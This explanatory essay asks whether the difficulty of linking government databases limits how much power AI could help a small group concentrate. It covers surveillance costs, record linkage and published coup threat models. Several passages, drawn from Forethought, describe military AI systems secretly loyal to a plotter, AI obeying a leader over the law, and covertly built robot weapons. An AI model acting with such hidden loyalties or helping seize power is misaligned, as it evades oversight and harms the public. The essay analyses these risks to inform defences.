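# Does the difficulty of joining up computer systems limit how much power AI can concentrate?

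## What integration friction is, and three ways it could limit power

Integration friction is the time, money, consent and skill needed to make separate computer systems and datasets work together. Every large organisation has some. A tax office, hospital or bank may run hundreds of systems that different managers bought over several decades for different jobs, and many of them cannot exchange records until somebody builds a link. Auditors have long treated this as a waste of public money. Integration friction now matters politically too, because artificial intelligence (AI) could help a government or company gain far more control than it has today, but AI can work only with the data and systems it can reach.

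Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case much more narrowly, as one in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The broader definition is more useful here because friction would matter long before anyone reached the extreme.

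The discussion below covers two forms of power concentration. In the first, a state watches and controls its population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) observes that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of doing this. In the second, a small group runs institutions without needing many people's cooperation. Rulers have always depended on officers and clerks who could refuse an order or delay carrying it out. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group might instead seize a government using AI systems and no human helpers.

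Surveillance mostly requires reading records, while running an institution with software also requires changing them. A program that pays salaries or issues permits must be able to write to the payroll or the permit register, and a mistake there does damage at once.

### Four steps from a record to coercion

A government turns information into control by collecting data about people, linking it across databases, analysing it and acting on the results. For example, a government might want to punish people who attended a demonstration, including a nurse who drove there.

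A roadside camera can photograph a driver's number plate automatically. Collecting data on someone's movements used to involve heavy friction, because following a person took other people. When the FBI and the Washington police suspected a nightclub owner, Antoine Jones, of drug trafficking, they fixed a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep and received more than 2,000 pages of location data in 28 days. Agents had to return to the Jeep once, to change the battery. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that cheap tracking evades the ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility", quoting an earlier case. Those checks are money and consent, two of the ingredients of integration friction.

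The camera's record holds a plate number, a place and a time, but no name. The police need the vehicle register to get her name, and a tax or payroll database to learn where she works. Each step requires a connection between two systems and some way to establish that the A. Novak in one is the Anna Novak in the other. Where no connection exists, people join the records by hand. For example, people can apply online for Pension Credit, a UK benefit, but case workers then retype the answers into several separate systems, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025).

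A person or program must next work out what the joined file means, such as whether the nurse was marching or driving to a shift two streets away. This analysis used to take trained staff many hours, and it is the step AI has changed most. During a contract dispute with the US military, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He noted that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. But the program still needs the data in a form it can use. In the UK government's survey of public-sector leaders, only 27% thought their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive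 view of their own operations.

Taking action involves even more systems and people. To suspend the nurse's licence, the government needs the nursing regulator to agree. To arrest her, it needs officers and a current address. Sometimes the systems are already connected. The Home Office and the UK's driver licensing agency built a service that sends a driver's licence photo to an officer's handheld device at the roadside. Forty-one police forces use it, and it makes the checks up to 66% faster.

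### Code, people and law

The most visible friction is technical and comes from old code, missing interfaces and mismatched formats. Much of it is in legacy systems, which are old software that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. Official definitions of "legacy" vary, so the statistics are hard to compare across countries. The UK government counts a system as legacy if, for example, the supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Department of Defense uses the word for systems due to be retired within three years, and that some agencies have no standard definition.

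GAO identified the eleven federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. The two Treasury systems among them used assembly code and COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and the number of people who can maintain either is shrinking. The UK tax authority also has COBOL systems, and must add extra software to them before they can pass data to other programs. Systems with newer code can still be hard to join, because two databases can use the same word for different things. If "household" means everyone at an address in one database and a family that claims benefits together in the other, combining their records could produce errors even if the data transfers perfectly.

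Organisational friction comes from agencies that guard their data and staff who resist. It is one reason for data silos, which are datasets that one body holds and others cannot readily use for technical, organisational or legal reasons. The UK's environment department told the government's reviewers that its own arm's-length agencies regard their data as proprietary. In extreme cases, an organisation that had supplied data could not get it back. Some of this reluctance is territorial, but some is prudent. Officials feared blame if shared data contained errors, and worried that a large pool of salaries, addresses and immigration records would attract fraud.

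Legal friction consists of bans on sharing data and the paperwork needed to comply with them. Parliament has passed laws meant partly to make sharing easier, including the Digital Economy Act 2017, but the UK government found that negotiating data-sharing agreements is still laborious for agencies and that they can do little to enforce them.

Different kinds of pressure overcome these obstacles. Engineers and money can reduce technical friction, and AI that writes code affects this kind most directly. A president can quickly remove a reluctant agency head, but that doesn't replace the agency's old COBOL code. Legal friction lasts as long as somebody enforces the law. The kinds also overlap. If only a few programmers understand a payment system, their skill is a technical matter and their willingness to help is an organisational one. A small group that hoped to rule without other people's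 cooperation might still need these programmers to cooperate.

### Twenty databases

Suppose a government wants each of its 20 databases to exchange records with every other. Each database needs a connection to the 19 others, which makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connections, counting each connection once. For n databases the number is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. A twenty-first database would need 20 new connections. If each database connected only to a central hub instead, the government would need 20 connections, and a twenty-first database would add one.

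The software architect Gregor Hohpe sets out this arithmetic in *Hub and Spoke [or] Zen and the Art of Message Broker Maintenance* (2003) and points out that a hub that merely passes messages along does not reconcile their formats. If all 20 databases store their records differently, the hub still needs a translator for each of the 190 pairs. A common format reduces this to 20 two-way translators, because each database needs translation only into and out of that one standard. But devising a format that suits all 20 owners is an organisational problem, and in Hohpe's experience the effort is "all too rarely blessed with success".

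The figure of 190 also overstates the usual difficulty because, as Hohpe points out, real systems seldom all need to be connected to each other. A police force that wants the names of people at a demonstration can start with one connection, from the cameras to the vehicle register. Anyone who argues that total surveillance is impractical because governments have so many databases has to show that the surveillance needs most of them.

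A hub also gives power to whoever runs it, because all traffic passes through it and the operator can log the messages and control where they go. The operator is often a systems integrator, a firm that connects an organisation's separate systems and then runs the result. Joining 20 databases through a hub takes less work than connecting them directly, but it lets one operator watch all 20.

### Telling who is who

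Connecting two databases is of little use until someone works out which records refer to the same person, a task called record linkage. The task is easy when both databases hold a shared identifier, a number or key, such as a national ID number, that marks the same person in each. A computer then only has to find the records whose identifiers match.

Identifying numbers are often missing or wrong. Patients of the UK's National Health Service have an NHS number, but *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, a project that joined emergency care records, found a valid one on only 14.4% of ambulance incidents, compared with 99.7% of inpatient episodes and 98.0% of emergency department visits. Joining two datasets successfully depends on the quality of the identifiers in both, as *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* notes, so errors in one can prevent a match even when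 the other is accurate.

Without the number, linkage relies on details such as name, postcode and birth date. One approach applies fixed rules, such as requiring sex, birth date and postcode all to agree. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, such rules seldom join two different people but tend to miss true matches, because a single typing error or house move breaks the agreement. Probabilistic linkage instead adds to a score for each detail that agrees and subtracts for each that disagrees, giving more weight to agreements that are rare between strangers. A common scoring method takes the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier an agreement is if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two strangers. If birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, two strangers share one about once in 21,900 pairs, so a matching birth date is worth about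 14 points. A matching sex is worth about one. Somebody then has to choose the score above which a pair counts as a match. Lowering that threshold misses fewer true matches but joins more records that belong to different people.

A name and birth date together are not enough to identify someone in a large population, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. For the same reason, linking every pair of 20 databases takes 190 connections. For example, 1,000 voters with the same name form 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about 23 of those pairs will share a birth date by chance.

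In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) faced this problem nationally when they looked for people who had voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election. Among some 126 million vote records, they found about three million pairs with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They estimated how many pairs would match by chance, allowing for how names and birthdays cluster, and concluded that 97% of the votes cast under a shared name and birth date came from two different people. They checked this method in a group of states that compared the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers. The model's estimate for those states was 99.4%, and comparing the digits gave 99.5%.

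Bad data made the problem worse. About 14% of the vote records listed a birthday on the first of a month, when roughly 3% should have, because election officials sometimes enter the first when they do not know the real date.

Indiana had told its registrars to cancel a registration if another state held a newer one under the same name and birth date. Goel and colleagues estimated that such a policy could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Better matching would not have solved the problem, because even a correct match does not show that the older registration is out of use. Of the roughly 26,000 registrations they identified as true duplicates, fewer than ten had produced two votes, while in more than 2,500 cases the person had voted only on the older registration, the one the rule would cancel.

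Speed is no longer the obstacle to linking records. Splink, a free matching tool from the UK's Ministry of Justice, can link a million records a minute, but it cannot supply a number that nobody wrote down.

### Delay, ceiling and filter

Friction could limit power by making it arrive later (a delay), by stopping it at a lower level (a ceiling), or by directing it towards those who face the least friction (a filter). People who argue about friction often have different effects in mind.

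Federal modernisation in the US illustrates delay. In 2019 GAO named ten critical legacy systems that most needed replacing. By February 2025 agencies had finished three. They planned to complete four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and the tenth had no completion date. A government whose plans for control depended on systems like these would wait a long time, but it would eventually get most of them.

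The voter file is an example of a ceiling. An official who has only names and birth dates cannot reliably tell a double voter from two people who share both, and ten more years or a faster computer would not help, because the file lacks the information needed. The ceiling disappears once someone provides the Social Security digits. How firm a ceiling is therefore depends on whether the missing data exists somewhere and whether its owner can refuse to share it.

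Friction acts as a filter when some organisations face more of it than others. Legacy technology makes up about 10% of the systems in some British police forces and about 70% in others. If every force got the same AI tool on the same day, those with modern systems would probably put it to work first. Likewise, a new company with one clean database would probably start using the tool before an old ministry with two hundred.

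Whether friction limits how much power AI can concentrate may therefore depend on the effect. Friction could impose a long delay without imposing a ceiling. The filter could even increase concentration, unlike the other two effects. If friction slows twenty ministries but spares one security service or company, power may end up in fewer hands than it would have without friction.

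## The case that friction is a real brake

The case that friction will limit AI-driven power concentration rests mostly on arguments made for other purposes. Two computer scientists explained why they expect AI to take decades to transform society. Economists explained why central planners fail, a political scientist described what states must record before they can govern, and privacy lawyers worked out what it costs to follow a suspect. Each argument identifies a real obstacle, but some would last much longer than others.

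### Why AI may spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, even if the models improve quickly.

They first argue that a technology affects society when people use it, not when somebody invents it. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. For example, a model that can interpret millions of number plate records is an invention, and a tool that lets police officers search those records in plain English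 is an innovation. A police force adopts the tool when it decides to use it. Diffusion would mean that most forces used it routinely and had changed their procedures to act on the results.

They argue that organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. With colleagues, they had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether they would commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, largely because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the medical records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so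 in testing it partly relied on a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

This caution depends on whom a mistake harms. The sepsis tool's false alarms overwhelmed the hospitals' own doctors, so hospitals had good reason to be careful. If a police force wrongly lists the nurse as a demonstrator, the mistake harms her. A government that wants to frighten people away from demonstrations might not mind a few errors and might even find them useful.

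Organisations also change slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers have to learn how each sector works, and sometimes each organisation, and privacy rules restrict the data they can see. Joining up a ministry's computer systems involves similar friction. If only two long-serving clerks know that "household" has different meanings in two databases, a program that reads both may combine them wrongly.

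In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't expect better AI to remove these obstacles. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Making a model more capable does not change a liability law or get an agency to hand over its data. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

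They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Even then, he argued, no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what stops AI capabilities from turning into social change. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast this happens. They contrast their view with "technological determinism", their term for the belief that superintelligence will transform society by itself and remove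 such bottlenecks.

### Slow does not mean safe

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that slow diffusion protects people from tyranny. Their 2025 essay lists mass surveillance, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and authoritarianism among the systemic risks of AI. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks become "far more important" than catastrophes such as a superintelligent system escaping control, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which took generations and still brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality.

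They also assume in their policy advice that friction will not prevent power concentration. They want governments to promote competition, spread AI widely and have several regulators instead of one. In slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. He also recommends there that governments help AI spread faster and invest in digitisation and open data. He treats slow adoption mainly as a problem that governments should reduce, and some of the reforms he recommends would also make databases easier to join.

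The essay is also limited in what it can show about political power, for two reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their argument doesn't cover the organisations that would matter most if a small group tried to take over a state by force. Many of their speed limits also depend on regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses. A government, unlike a hospital, can rewrite its own rules, so people who use AI to gain power may control these external limits on it.

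### What a central office cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made an earlier version of the point about unwritten knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that no central planner could collect the facts needed to run an economy, because millions of people each know a few of them and the facts keep changing. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why.

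If Hayek is right, some friction would remain even if all databases could exchange records. A ministry could join all 20 of its databases and still lack facts that nobody had recorded. It might not be able to get them all by asking, because some exist only once people make choices.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey applies Hayek's argument to technology in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an article in the IMF's magazine. He argues that Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but struggled when technology changed unpredictably. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, then fell behind in computing. Its electronics city, Zelenograd, answered to central planners, while firms in Silicon Valley could each try something different.

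Frey thinks China is now repeating part of this mistake. Its government steers licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates, and provinces experiment less than they used to. Officials pursue crude targets such as the number of patents, so applicants flood the registries with low-value filings. Joining more databases would not solve this problem, because officials judged by a number have a reason to inflate it, however quickly it reaches the government.

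But Frey's subject is productivity, and a government can hold on to power while its economy does badly. The Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years before it collapsed. Finding out who attended a demonstration is also more like the standardised operations that planners can manage than like inventing a new industry. The knowledge argument therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that mass surveillance is feasible. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that institutions can run without people's cooperation, because a program that replaced the staff of a hospital or port would need much of what they know. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly do not think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

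### Records simple enough to govern with

Hayek asked what a planner needs to know to run an economy well, and in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) the political scientist James Scott asked what a ruler needs to know to govern at all. He calls a society "legible" when officials can tell from their records who people are, where they live and what they own. Early modern rulers mostly could not do this. Villagers often had no permanent surname, the size of a bushel varied from town to town, and only local people knew who had the right to farm which field. So tax collectors and army recruiters had to rely on local informants, who often had reasons to mislead them.

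Rulers responded by simplifying what they governed. They introduced standard measures and land registers, and required fixed surnames. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from an official catalogue. Fixed surnames were an early shared identifier that let clerks match a name on the tax roll to the same name on a court or conscription list.

The new records omitted whatever officials did not need, and this sometimes caused disaster. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters who wanted timber they could easily count and sell replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first planting did well, but later ones yielded much less, partly because the soil had depended on the variety of plants the foresters had cleared away.

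Scott's history supports the idea that friction is a brake, because it describes rulers who could not tax or conscript people they could not identify, though it also describes how rulers removed that obstacle. The US voter file lacked a reliable identifier, but a government with enough power over its population can issue everyone a number and refuse services to anyone who does not use it.

A crude record may also be good enough for coercion. The forester's simplified plan failed because he needed healthy trees, but a tax collector can still find a farmer using a register that omits how he looks after his soil. How much missing knowledge limits a government depends on how much it needs the people it controls to do well.

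### Cost as a substitute for law

Scott's villagers had some protection because officials found it hard to learn about them. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden argues that such difficulty can protect people much as a law would. He borrows a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, under which a person has a right when others have a duty not to do something to them. If others refrain because the act is too difficult, the person has much the same protection, which Surden calls a structural right.

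Some barriers are deliberate, such as a fence around a field. Surden calls others latent structural constraints, meaning difficulties that exist only because of the current state of technology. One of his examples is paper court records, which were open to the public and could contain social security numbers and financial details. Finding those details meant visiting a records office, asking a clerk for large files and reading through perhaps thousands of pages. Few people did this, so lawmakers had little reason to prohibit it. When courts put searchable documents online, the protection disappeared, although no law had been repealed.

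Data silos often protect people in the same accidental way. An agency that bought a payroll system 30 years ago probably didn't consider whether the software would make demonstrators harder for the police to identify.

Surden thinks that structural barriers can be stronger than laws while they last. Drivers who break a speed limit risk a fine, and some take that risk, but they can't choose to exceed 100 miles an hour in a car whose software prevents it. Likewise, an official might break a law against compiling files on political opponents, but could not compile them from paper records that would take a lifetime to read. When a new technology makes such a task easier, the barrier weakens. Surden calls this a "rights-shift", in which people lose a protection that lawmakers may never have known they were relying on.

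Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker on a Jeep. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He joked that the same surveillance in the 18th century would have required a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for four weeks. Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the dollar value of those practical protections in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

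Kevin Bankston, a lawyer, and Ashkan Soltani, a privacy and security researcher, estimated what it cost federal agents to track one suspect covertly. An average FBI agent cost about $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a car unnoticed usually takes five cars, so that they can take over from one another. With a radio beeper, a transmitter whose signal agents can follow from a few miles away, it takes one car with two agents. The table gives their estimates for 28 days, the length of the tracking in *Jones*.

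| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Five agents on foot | $168,000 | $250.00 |
| One car following a beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | $1.19 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Labour accounts for nearly all of the difference. With a beeper, two agents still have to be on duty for all 672 hours, and their pay makes up $67,200 of the $70,760. Two agents can install a GPS tracker in an hour and remove it in another, which costs $200, and the monthly subscription adds about $40. The five cars therefore cost 770 times as much as the tracker.

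The number of people the police can follow changes accordingly. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said it had to obtain warrants for 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Bankston and Soltani calculated that following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI had. That assumes each agent works around the clock. At the 50-hour week they used to calculate agents' pay, continuous tracking would take about 17 agents per suspect, or some 50,000 in all.

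Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new tracking method as a violation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. By this test beepers are acceptable, because they cost about 40% as much as tailing someone with five cars, while GPS trackers are not, because they cost less than 1% as much as beepers. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. They accept that the practical protection has gone, and ask judges to replace it with a legal one.

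These numbers are the best evidence that cost once restrained the police, and that this restraint can vanish within a generation. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a beeper, but left open how it would rule if they could ever watch any citizen around the clock. By 2009 Sprint was selling police a month of a customer's location data for $30. The estimate for a beeper was more than 2,300 times higher. Inflation does not distort the comparison, because Bankston and Soltani priced agents' time at the same rate for both methods.

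Their estimates leave out the cost of reviewing the data, so someone who sees friction as a real brake could argue that the expense has only moved to that stage. The tracker in *Jones* produced more than 2,000 pages. If an agent took a minute over each page, reading them would cost about $1,670, or seven times as much as collecting them. Linking those locations to names and employers would cost more. But reading is also mostly labour, and AI is already making analysis much cheaper.

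### When delay would become a ceiling

Most of these arguments imply delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, describes the slow-diffusion position as the view that regulation, liability, infrastructure and organisational change "will delay adoption regardless of capability level". A long delay could still be valuable. Forty years would include ten US presidential elections, and voters could use that time to demand limits on surveillance. But the new laws would then be what limited the concentration of power, and friction would only have postponed the danger until they passed.

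Anyone arguing that friction itself limits how much power AI can concentrate would need to identify an obstacle that remains after labour becomes cheap. The price of tracking a suspect fell sharply because nearly all of it was agents' time. Much of the friction in joining up computer systems is also people's time, including the hours that case workers spend retyping benefit applications and lawyers spend negotiating data-sharing agreements. But cheaper labour does not directly supply facts that nobody has recorded, or the consent of people who can refuse.

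Defenders would also need to show that control depends on those facts or on that consent. Hayek's shipper knows things about half-empty steamers that no ministry could know, but the police can arrest him without knowing them. The nursing regulator's refusal to suspend the nurse's licence protects her only if the government can neither replace the regulator nor punish her in another way, such as by pressuring her employer.

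The obstacle must also hold for the particular group seeking power. Average adoption rates across an economy are weak evidence about a security service with a large budget, secret data and no duty to explain its errors. A government IT programme that finished ten years late is evidence of delay. If a determined government kept failing at the same task even with more money and better tools, that would be evidence of a lasting limit.

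## The case that friction will give way

Researchers who fear that AI will help a small group seize power write mostly about the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and rarely about old software. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end rulers' dependence on these people, because a leader could replace them all with AI systems that obey only that leader.

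The AI they have in mind outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and public administration, and can control robots. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond any existing system, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

They do not discuss the cost of connecting databases. But their reasoning extends to it easily, because most integration friction comes from people's time and people's consent. The argument needs five premises:

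1. Joining up computer systems mostly takes skilled labour.
2. AI can supply that labour cheaply and in huge quantities.
3. AI workers will not delay or refuse orders, as officials can.
4. Where old systems are too hard to connect, a ruler can build new ones beside them.
5. A ruler needs only a few systems to control a population.

If all five are true, friction would only briefly delay a ruler who had advanced AI.

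### Labour by the million

Hadshar explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why even a billionaire struggles to turn money into work. People have particular skills and dislike some tasks, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. She expects AI to remove these limits, because anyone with enough money and computing hardware can run more copies of it. Forethought estimated that an AI company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee.

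With that much labour, the US Treasury would no longer have to search for COBOL programmers. AI workers could read the old code, write translators between formats and check millions of doubtful matches. How well AI does this on real government systems has to be measured, but a large supply of competent AI programmers would remove much of the technical friction.

It would help less with getting permission. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) warned that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. One commenter on the piece blamed much of the slowness on several levels of approval, a procurement process and staff training, and expected these steps to take time even in a crisis.

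Suppose a ministry needs twelve months to connect two databases, eight for engineering and four for approvals. If AI did the engineering ten times as fast, the project would take 4.8 months. Even if the engineering took no time, the approvals would still take four months, so the ministry could never finish more than three times as fast as before.

But a ruler controls many of the approvals inside the government, though fewer of those that depend on courts, private companies or regional governments with their own records. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that leaders of autocracies such as China and Russia had already taken at least half the steps towards an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the remaining checks on their power. So permission is a weaker obstacle in the countries where he thinks the danger is greatest.

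Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. The two clerks who understand both meanings of "household" might not explain the difference, especially if they expect to lose their jobs because of the project. An AI system could sometimes work it out anyway, for example by noticing that one address often has several benefit claims. Where nobody recorded an identifying number, the ruler would have to collect it, which takes time and is hard to hide.

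### Workers who do not stall

Officials who disagree with an order can carry it out slowly, interpret it narrowly, refuse it or tell a journalist. Forethought considers this an important check on heads of state, particularly in bodies meant to restrain them, such as electoral commissions. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or "slow-roll" unlawful orders.

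Refusal can also work after a takeover. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers needed the rest of society to keep the country running. A ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might not, because AI could do the work of people who refused to cooperate.

Cheap AI labour could also strengthen a government before it replaced anyone. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. AI workers would let a leader use those powers against political opponents. For example, a tax authority with enough inspectors to examine one return in a hundred could use AI to examine every return from people who had organised demonstrations. This would need only a list of names and the tax authority's own records, so it would involve almost no integration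 friction.

Replacing officials is much harder, because someone has to give the AI the power to change their records as well as read them. A leader who wants to replace officials therefore needs their help first, and they can delay the work. They might still cooperate, because automating an office usually looks like an ordinary attempt to save money, and most staff may have no reason to suspect another motive.

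AI workers might also refuse orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI to obey leaders slavishly by default, and recommends that developers train it to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But a popular president might demand systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. The companies that supply the AI may not notice how a government uses it, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Depending on who decides how AI behaves, leaders might need its consent to act, or they might no longer need the consent of human workers.

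### Building beside the old systems

A ruler who can't connect 20 old databases might start again with a compulsory identity number and one new database that records each use of it, so nobody would have to understand the old code.

However, building a new system removes the friction in the software but much less of the friction in the data, because the new database would be empty at first. Copying the old records into it would bring back their errors and mismatched definitions, and asking everyone to register again would be slow and conspicuous.

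Weapons depend less on old records. Today, building a private army would take many people years, and a government would notice. Forethought suggests that AI could design and manufacture weapons in secret once it can do both the thinking and the physical work. A head of state might misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard, or the head of an AI company might convert its robot factories to make drones. In Davidson's version, the weapons never become part of the official armed forces, so the plotter doesn't have to integrate them with existing systems.

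The objection is that a drone factory needs more than AI labour. It also needs machine tools, chips, metal and electricity, and suppliers may ask questions. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 after mass production, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the secret robot army scenario depends entirely on a large intelligence explosion, in which AI recursively improves itself very rapidly. Without one, the need for hardware would probably block this route for a long time.

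### How few systems a ruler needs

Small forces have sometimes taken over countries. 80,000 Hours cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how this can happen. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, often by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory.

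Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with the secret loyalty of 10% of a country's military AI systems, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The plotter would then not have to connect the whole army's systems.

Surveillance might also need few connections. A government could do a great deal with five kinds of system: identity, payments, communications, location and armed force. The identity register would give the nurse's name and address, location data would place her at the demonstration, and her messages would show who had invited her. The government could then freeze her bank account or send officers to arrest her. Connecting each of the five systems directly to every other takes ten connections, compared with 190 for 20 databases.

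But coups in Dahomey and Ghana are weak evidence about rich democracies, where coups almost never happen. Ten soldiers can also seize a radio station more easily than they can pay pensions or keep hospitals open, and a new ruler who fails at those tasks may still need the old civil service. The premise is more convincing for surveillance and coercion than for running a country without its civil servants.

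### Rivals who also have AI

Opponents can use AI too. A legislator's staff could use it to search spending records for a secret surveillance project, and a civil liberties group could use it to draft a lawsuit in an afternoon. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other groups could keep it in check.

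Its reply is that access to AI may be very unequal. Governments and AI companies may keep the best models to themselves, and only a few people inside those organizations may be able to use them without restrictions. On AXRP, Davidson gave a second reason, which would apply even if every side had equally good models. Opponents cannot install their own AI on the government's robots, and their AI has no legal authority to issue a permit or an arrest warrant.

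Integration friction could make this imbalance worse, because data silos could hinder the government's critics more than the government. The police can analyse their own database, but a journalist who is not allowed to see it cannot, however good her AI model is.

Some proposed defences would create friction on purpose. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. An engineer who wanted the simplest system would leave out both precautions.

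### Slow adoption, then a rush

US agencies have adopted AI faster in recent years, but a handful of large agencies account for most of the use and clear bottlenecks remain, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies buy new technology very slowly, partly because existing suppliers resist competition. Hadshar agreed that this can happen, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because the United States feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. She expects rivalry between countries to drive armies to adopt AI too, though not necessarily fast, since the United States might move slowly if China did.

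She worries about slow procurement because an army that avoids new technology gets little practice at checking it. She fears that adoption will be "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast", and would prefer a steady, medium pace. If she is right, a long delay could make the eventual concentration of power more dangerous, because a frightened government would skip the safeguards.

The Manhattan Project is better evidence about building new systems than about connecting old ones. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, but they did not have to make what they built work with decades-old software. A government in a hurry would probably begin with systems that depend little on its existing records, such as drones.

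Vaintrob sees a different danger in delay. A government that falls too far behind could become unable to respond to threats from AI. Friction would then weaken the government relative to AI companies.

### A reason missing from the list

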